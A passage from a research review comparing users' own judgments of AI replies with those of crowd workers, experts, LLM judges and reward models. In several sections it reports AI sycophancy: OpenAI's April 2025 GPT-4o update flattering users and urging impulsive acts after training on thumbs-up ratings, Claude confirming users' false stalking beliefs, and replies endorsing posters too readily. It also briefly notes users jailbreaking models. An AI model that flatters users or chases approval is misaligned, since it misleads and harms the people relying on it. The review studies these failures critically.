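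Keeping only GPT-4's certain verdicts raised its accuracy substantially but discarded more than four-fifths of the items. On PRISM, the filter seems to have kept pairs in which one response was obviously better. Given only the participant's religion, GPT-4 still gave certain verdicts on 92 pairs, and 88% of them were right. A developer who kept only the certain verdicts would therefore learn least about the choices that depend on who the user is.

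The filter also works differently for each model. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, gave high-certainty answers for 758 of 998 PRISM pairs, and 75% of those answers were right. On OpinionQA, GPT-3.5's high-certainty answers were no more accurate than its low-certainty ones. A developer would therefore need some users' real choices to set the threshold, because a cutoff of 80 doesn't give the same accuracy for every model.

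### How far a profile can go

GPT-4 and the workers' majority both scored about 63% on the survey questions, which may be close to the most that these profiles allow. If 63% of the people who share a profile support a policy, a judge who sees only the profile can do no better than guess that each of them supports it, and will be wrong 37% of the time. More realistically, a profile makes the answers to some questions clear and gives little information about others. A judge who knew the answers to a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest at random would score about 63% (0.25 + 0.75/2).

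This limit is lower than the noise ceiling because the judge knows only what is in the profile. Two judges with the same score may have reached the limit, but people and models could also be overlooking the same clues.

The PRISM results reflect both this limit and users' own inconsistency. Dong and colleagues treat users' answers as always correct, but PRISM participants sometimes scored near-identical exchanges quite differently. Some of GPT-4's errors must therefore be on choices that no judge could have predicted. The share is unknown, because the pairs in this test may have been easier than average.

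Both the crowd workers and the models had the person's details, whereas annotators who label data for reward models usually have only the prompt. The study didn't measure how well people predict users' choices between chat replies, because no crowd worker judged a PRISM pair. The 63% accuracy on survey answers doesn't show how accurate they would be on chat replies, which can differ in quality in ways that survey answers can't.

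### Guessing what a writer felt

Outsiders who judge a response also have to interpret the message it answers. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people read emotions in social media posts. The study did not include assistant replies.

In one study, 123 social media users in the United States submitted posts from the past year and selected the emotions each one expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". This gave 729 posts, over half of which included images. Six other people then labelled each post. Three of them shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five language models labelled the posts as well.

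The majority labels agreed poorly with the writers' own. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, for both people and models. The next table gives precision (the share of the outsiders' labels that the writer had also given), recall (the share of the writer's labels that the outsiders found), and F1, which combines the two. All three are averaged over the emotions.

| Outsiders | Precision | Recall | F1 |
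|---|---|---|---|
| People with the writer's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People who differed on at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models' advantage came entirely from recall. The emotions they named were right no more often than those named by people who resembled the writer, but the models found more of the emotions the writer had chosen, presumably because they named more. An outsider who selects every plausible emotion will find most of the writer's, but this takes less insight than picking the right one.

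Human annotators did slightly better when they shared the writer's background, and the difference was statistically significant. Models also did slightly better when their instructions included the writer's demographic details, similar to the few points that a profile added on OpinionQA. Most of what distinguishes one writer from another isn't demographic.

The writers' labels aren't perfectly reliable either. Some people were labelling posts from months earlier, and Li and colleagues don't report asking anyone to label the same post twice. Misreading a writer's mood matters for rating responses only if it changes which response seems better. An annotator who mistakes an anxious question about a medical test for curiosity might prefer a brisk list of facts to a reassuring reply, but the study didn't test this.

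### Disagreement among people with the same information

People disagree about responses even when none of them has private knowledge of what the user wanted. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 professional annotators judge pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. The annotators chose the more helpful response in 700 conversations and the more harmless one in another 700, and they could also answer "neutral". Three annotators judged each conversation, and none of them had written it.

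The majority's label matched an individual annotator's label 79.8% of the time for harmlessness and 76.7% for helpfulness. Both figures overstate how well a group predicts a person, because the annotator's own vote counted towards the majority and the researchers left out conversations on which all three annotators gave different labels. At least two of the three annotators therefore always matched the majority, so neither figure could fall below two-thirds.

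A fairer measure is how often an annotator agreed with the other two when those two agreed with each other. A match rate of 79.8% implies that about 39 in every 100 conversations were unanimous and 61 were split two to one. Each unanimous conversation counts as three agreements, one per annotator, for a total of 117, and the split conversations add 61 disagreements, one for each annotator who was outvoted. Annotators therefore agreed with the other two in 117 of 178 cases, or 66%. The same calculation for helpfulness gives 56%. Random guessing among three options would match about a third of the time.

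He and colleagues also tried to predict each annotator's labels with language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given no information about the annotator, matched 48% of harmlessness labels and 50% of helpfulness labels. Most of its errors came from rarely choosing "neutral". Annotators chose it in 44% of harmlessness judgments and 31% of helpfulness judgments, while Claude chose it in 2% and 0.1%. When an annotator preferred one response, Claude picked the same one roughly 84% of the time for harmlessness and 73% for helpfulness, judging by the published averages.

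The best results came from showing Claude eight of the annotator's earlier judgments and the spoken reasons for each, which raised its accuracy to 58% and 56%. Across all the models and settings, using another annotator's examples instead lowered accuracy by about three points for harmlessness and four for helpfulness, so the models learned something about the individual. But on average, the predictions were not significantly better than always giving the annotator's most common label.

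The annotators differed partly in how they used the scale. Among the ten people who judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, those who often chose "neutral" on one task tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73). A developer can learn little from this rating habit about which responses a person would like. He and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no retest, so some of the disagreement may come from annotators rating inconsistently.

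*User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) found wider disagreement about privacy. The 94 participants rated replies that GPT-5 had written for 90 ready-made scenarios, such as answering a colleague's email or summarising a meeting. Wu and colleagues call the participants users, but none of them had written the prompts or needed the replies, so by this report's definition they were outsiders imagining themselves as the user.

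At least five people rated each reply. Participants called the reply helpful in 87% of ratings, but agreement among them was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36). In 30% of scenarios, at least two participants chose opposite ends of the five-point scale when rating whether the reply respected privacy norms. One reply mentioned children's names in a message asking a childcare support network for advice. Three participants thought this violated privacy and two thought the names were relevant to the request, a difference in standards, since everyone had the same facts.

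Five LLM judges agreed with each other much more closely, with an alpha of 0.78, but their average ratings correlated with participants' averages at only 0.24 to 0.68, depending on the model and the question. Noise in participants' ratings explains only part of the gap. If alpha is 0.36 for one participant, the average of five has a reliability of about 0.74 (5 × 0.36 / (1 + 4 × 0.36)), so a judge's scores could correlate with it at up to about 0.86, well above the correlations observed.

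The judges also made plain mistakes. In one scenario, Emily asked for job-hunting tips and the reply described another friend's upcoming interview. Four of the five participants noticed that it hadn't answered her, but all five models called it helpful in all 25 runs. The models' agreement was therefore not evidence that they were accurate. Similarly, discussion brought Chu's annotators to a consensus without bringing their judgments closer to the user's.

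### Separating the causes

To separate the effects of missing information, differences in taste and users' own inconsistency, researchers would need several judgments of the same pairs of responses. The user would choose twice, some weeks apart. An outsider would give their own preference, predict the user's choice from the prompt alone, and predict again after reading about the user. The improvement between the two predictions would measure how much the missing information mattered. The gap between the outsider's own preference and their prediction would indicate how far they thought the user's taste differed from theirs. The consistency of the user's two choices would give the noise ceiling, and any remaining shortfall below it would come from information the outsider still lacked or had misused.

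None of these studies did all of this. Dong and colleagues varied the information they provided, but only for language models, and they always provided some. Li and colleagues varied how closely the outsiders resembled the writer, but asked about emotions. The annotators in *PERSONAJUDGE* and the participants in the privacy study weren't predicting a particular user's choice. How often they disagreed with each other is still a useful baseline, because if outsiders agree with users about as often as they agree with each other, the study provides no evidence that users' private knowledge matters. Wakeling and colleagues found that these two rates of agreement were roughly equal for web pages when the searcher had described what they wanted.

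More information about a user doesn't always lead to better guesses. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model write statements about real users based on their past conversations with chatbots. Outside annotators found more problems with these statements than with ones based on invented conversations. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the 1,225 cases that annotators had marked as uncertain, it classed 54% as overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Another 16% presented details of a task as facts about the user, such as the five years of marketing experience claimed in a fictional cover letter.

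Models also marked 20% to 40% more of the statements as relevant to a new prompt than the annotators did. When models used the relevant statements to tailor responses, annotators found the tailored response no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases. But the annotators had never met the users, who took no part in the study. The users might have welcomed details that the annotators thought unnecessary, or been annoyed by ones the annotators found thoughtful.

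PRISM already has some of the data a better study would need, including users' profiles, their choices and some repeated ratings. Community Alignment includes annotators' written reasons for 44% of its comparisons, which could show whether an outsider who correctly predicted a choice also understood why the person made it. A study using either dataset would only need to recruit outsiders to make the predictions.

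## User feedback in deployed assistants compared with outside labels

Researchers had to recruit people for most of the comparisons so far, but companies that run assistants receive users' judgments all the time. ChatGPT and Claude let users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the conversations also contain clues, which researchers call implicit feedback. A user who writes "no, I meant the other file" has rejected the last answer, and one who asks the same question again in different words probably has too. Some clues are ambiguous, since a person who stops replying may have found what they needed or given up.

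Feedback on deployed assistants comes from people with real needs, unlike the crowd workers who acted out situations for the empathetic chatbots. But users decide when to give feedback, and outside raters rarely rate the same responses on the same scale, so most comparisons between user and outside ratings are indirect.

### Who gives feedback

Rating a response takes effort and brings the user little benefit. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, note that ordinary users may not want the burden of rating responses, or may rate them unreliably. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and warn that these ratings may over-represent problematic conversations.

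Low response rates do little harm if satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often. Suppose instead that 80% of users are satisfied, and 1% of the satisfied users and 3% of the dissatisfied ones click a thumb. Then 0.8% of all conversations receive a thumbs-up and 0.6% a thumbs-down, so the approval rate is 57%. Outside raters who judged a random sample of conversations exactly as the users would have would report 80%, and the 23-point gap would come entirely from the difference in response rates.

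Selection can also create false differences between kinds of conversation. Suppose people who ask for relationship advice are also satisfied 80% of the time, but the satisfied ones are more grateful and click twice as often, at 2%. Their approval rate would be 73%, 16 points higher, even though they are no more satisfied with the answers.

The mix of people who give feedback can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models improve, fewer users have clear failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up a growing share of the feedback. A developer could mistake this for a change in how people use the assistant.

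### Praise and complaints in public chat logs

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for implicit feedback in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the Chatbot Arena site, where people mostly test models. WildChat comes from people who shared their conversations in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT models, and it more closely reflects everyday use.

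The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled each user message after the first as praise, a complaint or neither. They counted a message as a complaint if the user rephrased the request, pointed out an error or asked for something the answer had left out. The table gives the number of messages that contained praise or a complaint.

| User's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
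| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Praise was rare, so most of this feedback was negative. However, the table greatly overstates how often users are dissatisfied. An earlier project had picked the LMSYS conversations because they contained feedback. Satisfied people also tend to leave, so most people who send a fifth message still want something. And the definition of a complaint is broad enough to include "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", although a user might think of the labels only after seeing a good plot.

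Outsiders can recognise a complaint fairly reliably. When two of the researchers labelled the same 54 or so conversations, their kappa for praise, complaint or neither was 0.74, much higher than the kappas for most judgments of which response is better. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did worse, finding 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback. That precision is hard to reconcile with the table, since labelling every message as feedback would have been right 83% of the time.

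Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find examples for a larger analysis, so the results of that analysis are tentative. In LMSYS, prompts that led to praise scored lower for quality than randomly chosen ones. Many came from users who were trying to make the model break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. In WildChat, prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality, which fits the expectation that people praise good answers to well-written requests.

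An outside rater following a developer's safety guidelines would mark down a harmful answer that its user had praised. Neither would have made a mistake, because the user and the developer want different things. Refusals explain few of the complaints, because they made up less than 3% of responses in both collections and were about as common before praise as before complaints.

### What outsiders learn from the user's next message

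A user's reaction can also help outsiders rate the response that came before it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) tested this with 100 replies from ReDial, a collection of over 11,000 conversations about film recommendations. In one example, a user asked for something light but thought-provoking, like *Inception* or *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. The reply recommended *The Matrix*, and the user answered that they had wanted a film by Christopher Nolan.

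The researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to see either just the request and the reply, or the user's next message as well. Three workers in each condition rated every reply from 0 to 100 on four qualities, and 84 people took part in all. GPT-3.5 rated the replies under the same two conditions. Two experts separately rated how satisfied they thought the user was. In each table cell, the first figure is without the next message and the second is with it. The last two columns show the Spearman correlation with the experts' ratings.

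| Quality | Workers' median rating | Workers and experts | GPT-3.5 and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71, 65 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.63, 0.52 |
| Usefulness | 70, 56 | 0.55, 0.66 | 0.45, 0.41 |
| Interestingness | 37, 50 | 0.31, 0.39 | 0.27, 0.21 |
| Quality of explanation | 25, 22 | 0.44, 0.42 | 0.54, 0.50 |

The workers' ratings of usefulness fell most when they could see the user's next message. Without it, they rated usefulness much as they rated relevance, presumably because their best guess was that a film that fit the request would be useful. From the next message, they sometimes learned that the user had already seen the film, or disliked something about it that the request hadn't mentioned. But fewer replies received very low ratings for usefulness when workers saw the next message, perhaps because some users were intrigued by a film that didn't match their request.

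GPT-3.5 had the same extra information as the workers but reacted differently. Its relevance ratings fell and its interestingness ratings changed significantly, but its usefulness ratings didn't change significantly. Its ratings also correlated less with the experts' on all four qualities, so it apparently used the extra information less well than the workers did. GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, and newer models might do better.

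A user's follow-up message contains both what the user needed and what they thought of the response. An outside rater who reads "I want Christopher Nolan movies" learns what would have been useful, but one who reads "That's not what I had in mind" can copy the user's opinion. The 14-point fall therefore doesn't measure how much outside raters would improve just from understanding the request better. To separate the two effects, researchers could give some raters the missing facts without the user's reaction.

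The evidence that outsiders became more accurate is also limited. With only 100 replies, the rise in the workers' correlation from 0.55 to 0.66 could be due to chance. The experts were outsiders too, so the users' actual satisfaction is unknown.

Siro and colleagues also argue that seeing the user's next message helps workers agree when a request is unclear. Of the roughly 50 replies on which workers disagreed most without the message, 18 to 25, depending on the quality being rated, were in the low-disagreement half with it. But about 25 would be there by chance if disagreement in the two conditions were unrelated. Across all the replies, Cohen's kappa fell from 0.70 to 0.57 for relevance when workers saw the message, and rose only for quality of explanation, from 0.24 to 0.28. The researchers' reading of individual cases is more persuasive. The message helped when a request was vague, when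 it contained several conditions and the worker couldn't tell which mattered most, and when the worker didn't know the films.

Some workers ignored the user's reaction even when they could see it. One justified a rating by writing that the film "seems to be liked by many so it is useful". Others gave recommendations high relevance scores because the user had accepted them, even though they didn't match the request.

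Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with a reward model as the outside rater. They took conversations from LMSYS in which the user had complained about the first answer, and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers for each. It wrote the "fresh" answer from the original request alone, and the "informed" answer after seeing the first answer and the complaint. The reward model then compared pairs of answers, first with only the original request and then with the complaint as well.

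| Comparison | Request only | Request and complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer beats the original | 86% | 81% |
| Informed answer beats the original | 61% | 89% |
| Informed answer beats the fresh one | 19% | 48% |
| Original model's second attempt beats its first | 25% | 58% |

The last row is the clearest case. After the user complained, the original model tried again. A reward model given only the first request scored the first attempt higher three times out of four, because the second attempt answered a complaint that wasn't in the reward model's input. Outside raters who judge answers against the first request alone can likewise rate a more generic response above one that fits what the user turned out to want.

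However, the users never rated the new answers, and the reward model may favour any answer that repeats words from the complaint. Even when it was shown the complaint, the reward model preferred the informed answer to the fresh one only 48% of the time. Using a better model to write the answer mattered more than knowing what the user disliked.

### Learning from whether people reply

Pang and colleagues asked whether a chatbot could improve from users' behaviour alone. They used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a public Meta chatbot, and the messages users sent back between August 2022 and January 2023. For each reply, they recorded whether the user answered, how long the answer was, and whether its tone was positive or joyful.

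They then trained a small model to predict one of these signals from the conversation up to that point. For each new message, BlenderBot generated 20 replies, and they used the small model to pick the one it rated most likely to produce the desired reaction. Five crowd workers compared each chosen reply with BlenderBot's usual one, and the majority decided the winner. The second column of the table is the share of comparisons the new reply won minus the share it lost. GPT-3.5 judged whether the replies were controversial or unfriendly.

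| Signal used to choose replies | Net wins | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BlenderBot's usual replies) | – | 17% | 9% |
| User replies at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User replies with 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| User's reply is joyful and has 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Outside raters didn't prefer the replies most likely to keep people talking. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies sometimes provoke the user into answering again. With 200 replies per row, the rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% is barely within the range that chance could produce, but the fall to 8.5% probably isn't. The raters' instructions described a good reply as "sensible, engaging, and friendly", which gave them reason to mark down provocative ones. Nobody measured whether users enjoyed these exchanges.

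The study also reports how well its outside raters agreed. The researchers served as the expert raters for 200 of the comparisons, with the replies in random order. Everyone could call a tie. The kappas in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Raters | Same verdict | Opposite winners | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and crowd majority | 86% | 6.5% | 0.79 |
| Experts and GPT-3.5 | 64.5% | 14% | 0.46 |
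| Crowd majority and GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 20.5% | 0.30 |

The 86% agreement is unusually high for judgments of chat replies. Combining five votes removes much of the noise, the researchers discarded workers who failed too many check questions with obvious answers, and both groups applied the same short definition of a good reply. But none of these raters was the user, so the figure doesn't measure whether users would have agreed.

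GPT-3.5 fell short partly because it called fewer ties than people did, in 17% of comparisons versus about 31%. When both sides named a winner, GPT-3.5 agreed with the experts 78% of the time, compared with 90% for the crowd. Averaged over many comparisons, its verdicts still led to similar conclusions about which signals worked.

### Conversations that users liked and a classifier flagged

Sharma and colleagues compared users' approval with an outside assessment on a much larger scale. They looked for conversations with a potential for what they call disempowerment, meaning the conversations could lead people to false beliefs, moral judgments that weren't really their own, or actions that went against their values. In one group of conversations, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or government agencies were stalking them. In another, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared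 to send word for word.

The outside rater, Claude Opus 4.5, graded three kinds of potential harm in each conversation (to beliefs, value judgments and actions) as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted.

The researchers first measured how common these patterns were in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The potential to distort beliefs was severe in 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300. Signs that beliefs had been distorted appeared in 0.048%, and signs of actions the user regretted or that didn't reflect their values appeared in 0.018%. The potential for moderate or severe harm of any kind was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

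Most of those conversations had no rating, so the comparison with approval uses a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumb between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers calculated the share of thumbs that were up, and compared the flagged conversations with the average:

- Approval was above average where the potential for harm was moderate or severe, for all three kinds of harm.
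- It was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief.
- It was substantially below average where users seemed to have made a judgment or taken an action that wasn't true to their values.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to what the users knew. People who have come to believe something false don't realise it, so they have no reason to click thumbs-down, whereas people who sent a message that backfired often know that it did. On this view, users' ratings are least reliable when they can't see the harm, which is also when outside raters could add the most.

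Part of the pattern may come from how the classifier worked. It relied on what users said, and it counted remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs that someone had adopted a false belief. People who write that are probably more likely to click thumbs-up, whatever they believe. The signs of a regretted action included users blaming Claude, so low approval is unsurprising there. The ratings of potential harm have less of this problem because they depend more on what Claude did, but they also depend partly on how readily users accepted its advice.

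Selection could also explain some of the higher approval. Some of the flagged conversations ran to dozens of exchanges, and people who stay that long may be both more satisfied and more willing to leave a rating. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so a different mix of subjects can't explain it. They acknowledge that each rating applies to a whole conversation, and that they can't know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Since 2023, researchers have run controlled experiments on flattering answers, which address this question more directly.

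The classifier's accuracy is uncertain too. Its grade was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is an easy test when there are only four levels. A classifier that always answered "mild" would pass on every conversation that a person hadn't graded "severe".

Finally, the researchers tested whether a reward model shared the users' preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, such as a user asking what to do about a personal decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt 32 times, and a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness scored the answers. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common disempowering answers were. The reward model therefore didn't discourage such answers, but it didn't favour them either, although the thumbs data suggested it would. The prompts were artificial, and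 the model that graded the answers sometimes gave different grades to essentially identical answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that had positive ratings from users but had raised doubts among its own testers. It released the update on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

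OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and does not quantify any of these effects.

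Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers and product usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour well. None of them explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the model because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

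The trial with users was a weaker check than it looked, because the company had partly trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings as evidence of quality. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and the trial. The testers' opinions didn't depend on the thumbs data, so they were a more useful check, even though there were fewer testers and their objections were vague.

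After the release, OpenAI monitored how people used the model, internal signals and users' feedback. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first public explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users' feedback supported the decision to launch and was also among the things OpenAI monitored before withdrawing the update, though the company doesn't say which kind of feedback changed its mind.

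OpenAI now says it will block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good. It also says it will give more weight to testers' judgment. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to run an early trial with users who volunteer to give direct feedback.

The episode doesn't show how far to trust expert testers in general. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, so we can't calculate how often such warnings are right. The users and testers also rated different responses, because each had their own conversations with the model.

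## When users' ratings are checked against results

Ratings alone can't show whether users or outside raters are right, but in a few experiments researchers also measured a result, such as how much of a crossword people solved or how willing they were to apologise after a quarrel. Users' ratings often didn't match these results, though the mismatch was less consistent than the papers' titles suggest.

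### Crosswords with a fluent helper

Besides the summarising task, Lee and colleagues had 350 crowd workers solve crosswords with help from a language model. Each worker used one of four models on one of five puzzles, and spent about 30 minutes filling in the grid and sending the model questions. The model received only the latest message and nothing else about the puzzle. Afterwards the workers rated the model, and the researchers counted the letters each worker got right.

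| Model | Letters correct | Helpfulness (out of 5) | Fluency (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 63% | 3.14 | 3.65 |
| Jumbo | 56% | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| Davinci | 55% | 1.92 | 2.26 |
| TextBabbage | 47% | 2.27 | 3.14 |

TextDavinci and TextBabbage are the instruction-trained versions of GPT-3 from the summarising task. Davinci is GPT-3 without that training, and Jumbo is a model from AI21 Labs.

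TextDavinci was the workers' favourite model, and its users also did best overall. Workers found it significantly more helpful on all five puzzles, but its users were significantly more accurate on only one. On a puzzle labelled NYT-1, users of TextDavinci and TextBabbage did worse than users of the other models, although TextDavinci's users were more likely to call their model helpful.

The result of one puzzle in five is weaker evidence against the ratings than it sounds, because each model had only 17 or 18 workers per puzzle. Judging by the overall standard errors, two models would have to differ by about 18 points on a single puzzle for the gap to be significant. TextDavinci's overall lead over Davinci and Jumbo was seven or eight points, so the experiment would usually miss an advantage of that size. NYT-1 is better evidence against the ratings, because ratings and accuracy pointed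 in opposite directions on that puzzle.

The ratings of TextBabbage are also suspicious, because its users had the lowest accuracy yet found it about as helpful as Davinci and Jumbo and much more fluent. When 342 other workers took a multiple-choice quiz with the same four models, they rated TextBabbage 3.84 for helpfulness and Jumbo 3.26, but answered 52% of questions correctly with TextBabbage and 54% with Jumbo. Lee and colleagues suggest that users mistake fluent, confident errors for help. For example, TextBabbage told one worker that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup.

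Everyone in the crossword experiment had a model, so their results can't be compared with those of people working alone. In the quiz, workers answered half the questions without help, and TextDavinci's users beat unaided workers in all five subjects, so they had good reason to rate it highly. The model's usefulness may have been harder to judge in the crosswords because it depended so much on the clue. TextDavinci's users solved 78% of clues about factual knowledge but 42% of those that relied on wordplay, and a person who remembers the successes could easily overrate the model.

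### The same model, advertised differently

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested whether users' ratings of a model depend on what they were told beforehand as well as on their experience with it. Each of 162 crowd workers used one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Before starting, each worker saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the workers saw a description of the model they were about to use, a third saw a stronger model from the same family, and the rest saw a weaker one. The researchers call the second group oversold and the third undersold.

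The workers then used the model for three tasks: trying to reproduce a picture, writing a persuasive message applying for a sales job, and making up funny phrases from sets of initials, such as "Prolific Users Get Tired" for PUGT. GPT-5, the outside rater, scored the finished work against a written rubric.

Before using the model, oversold workers rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average and undersold workers at 4.79. Both groups' impressions became more accurate after three tasks, but the oversold workers still had the better impression. The best model in a family can't be oversold, so two-thirds of the oversold workers had the weakest model and none had the strongest, while the reverse was true for the undersold workers. If impressions had matched real capability, the undersold workers would have had the better impression after the tasks.

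Each step up in the real model's capability raised the score for the work by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step in advertising from undersold to oversold raised it by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. The p-value of 0.276 implies a 95% interval for the advertising effect of roughly −0.11 to 0.39, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

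The advertising did change how people worked. On the initials task, workers to whom the model had been oversold sent more and shorter messages than those to whom it had been undersold, and the phrases they submitted were about twice as close to the model's wording. The researchers suggest that the oversold workers kept asking for the brilliant answer they had expected, while the undersold workers did more of the thinking themselves.

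Morabito and colleagues also looked for predictors of the change in each person's impressions from start to end. In the table, 0.47 means that a person who scored one standard deviation higher on the predictor changed their rating by 0.47 standard deviations more.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
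| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Rise in the user's confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The researchers conclude that experience, not output, drives impressions, but this is probably too strong because their measure of output, GPT-5's scores, was noisy. On a subsample, those scores correlated with human raters' scores at 0.30, the same level at which the human raters' scores correlated with each other. The usual correction for noise implies that GPT-5's scores correlate with real quality at only about 0.55 (0.30/√0.30). Applying it would raise the 0.11 in the table to about 0.2 and the top of its confidence interval to nearly 0.5. Quality may well have had a modest effect on how intelligent the model seemed.

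Unlike quality, the other two predictors came from the same people as the impressions, which gave them an advantage. Morabito and colleagues point out that the questions differed in scale, timing and subject, but a person whom the model has disappointed will probably still rate it low on all of them.

The paper's abstract extends the finding to the votes behind public leaderboards. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, which removes most of the problem unless voters recognise a model by its style. Ratings inside a product lack this protection, since a person who clicks a thumb in ChatGPT knows which company made the model and has often read about its launch.

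### Emotional support that agrees too readily

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether experts who read emotional-support conversations notice something about the answers that ordinary people miss. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote three replies to each of 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice: one with no special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a licensed therapist.

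The researchers scored nine behaviours in three groups. Someone might write that a friend cancelled dinner because she has never cared about them.

- "That must have hurt" is an example of Soothe, which covers comforting the person, calming them and affirming their worth.
- "Could something have come up at work?" is an example of Reframe, which covers offering another interpretation, explaining the person's reaction and gently questioning their moral judgments.
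- "She obviously doesn't value you" is an example of Endorse, which covers agreeing with the person's explanation of events, agreeing with their judgment of other people and heightening the emotion.

Replies written as a friend or as a therapist soothed more than the plain ones. The friend's replies endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist's endorsed less and reframed more. The friend's replies agreed with the poster's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist's did, and with the poster's moral judgments 7 points more often.

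Chi and colleagues then had 94 American crowd workers each judge the three replies to one post, using 30 of the posts. The workers rated the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness, the therapist's 2.78 and the plain ones 2.73, differences that could easily be due to chance. Their desirability ratings didn't differ significantly either. The workers also looked for the nine behaviours. The table shows how often the majority of about three workers found a behaviour that two clinically trained raters had both marked as present, and how often the majority correctly reported that a behaviour was absent.

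| Behaviour | Kappa between the two experts | Kappa between LLM judges and experts | Workers found it when present | Workers cleared it when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.67 and 0.72 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.71 and 0.65 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.63 and 0.65 | 60% | 86% |

Despite the paper's title, the study compares two kinds of outside rater, because all the workers were reading replies to strangers' posts. The researchers acknowledge that people seeking help for their own distress might judge differently. Someone who already believes a friend has never cared about them would probably find it even harder to notice a reply that agrees too readily, but nobody tested this.

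The 60% is also imprecise, because it comes from 18 of 30 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from 42% to 75%. The experts agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement. Agreement between the workers' average ratings of endorsement and the experts' average was 0.41, about the same as between the two experts, although averaging makes the workers' agreement look better here.

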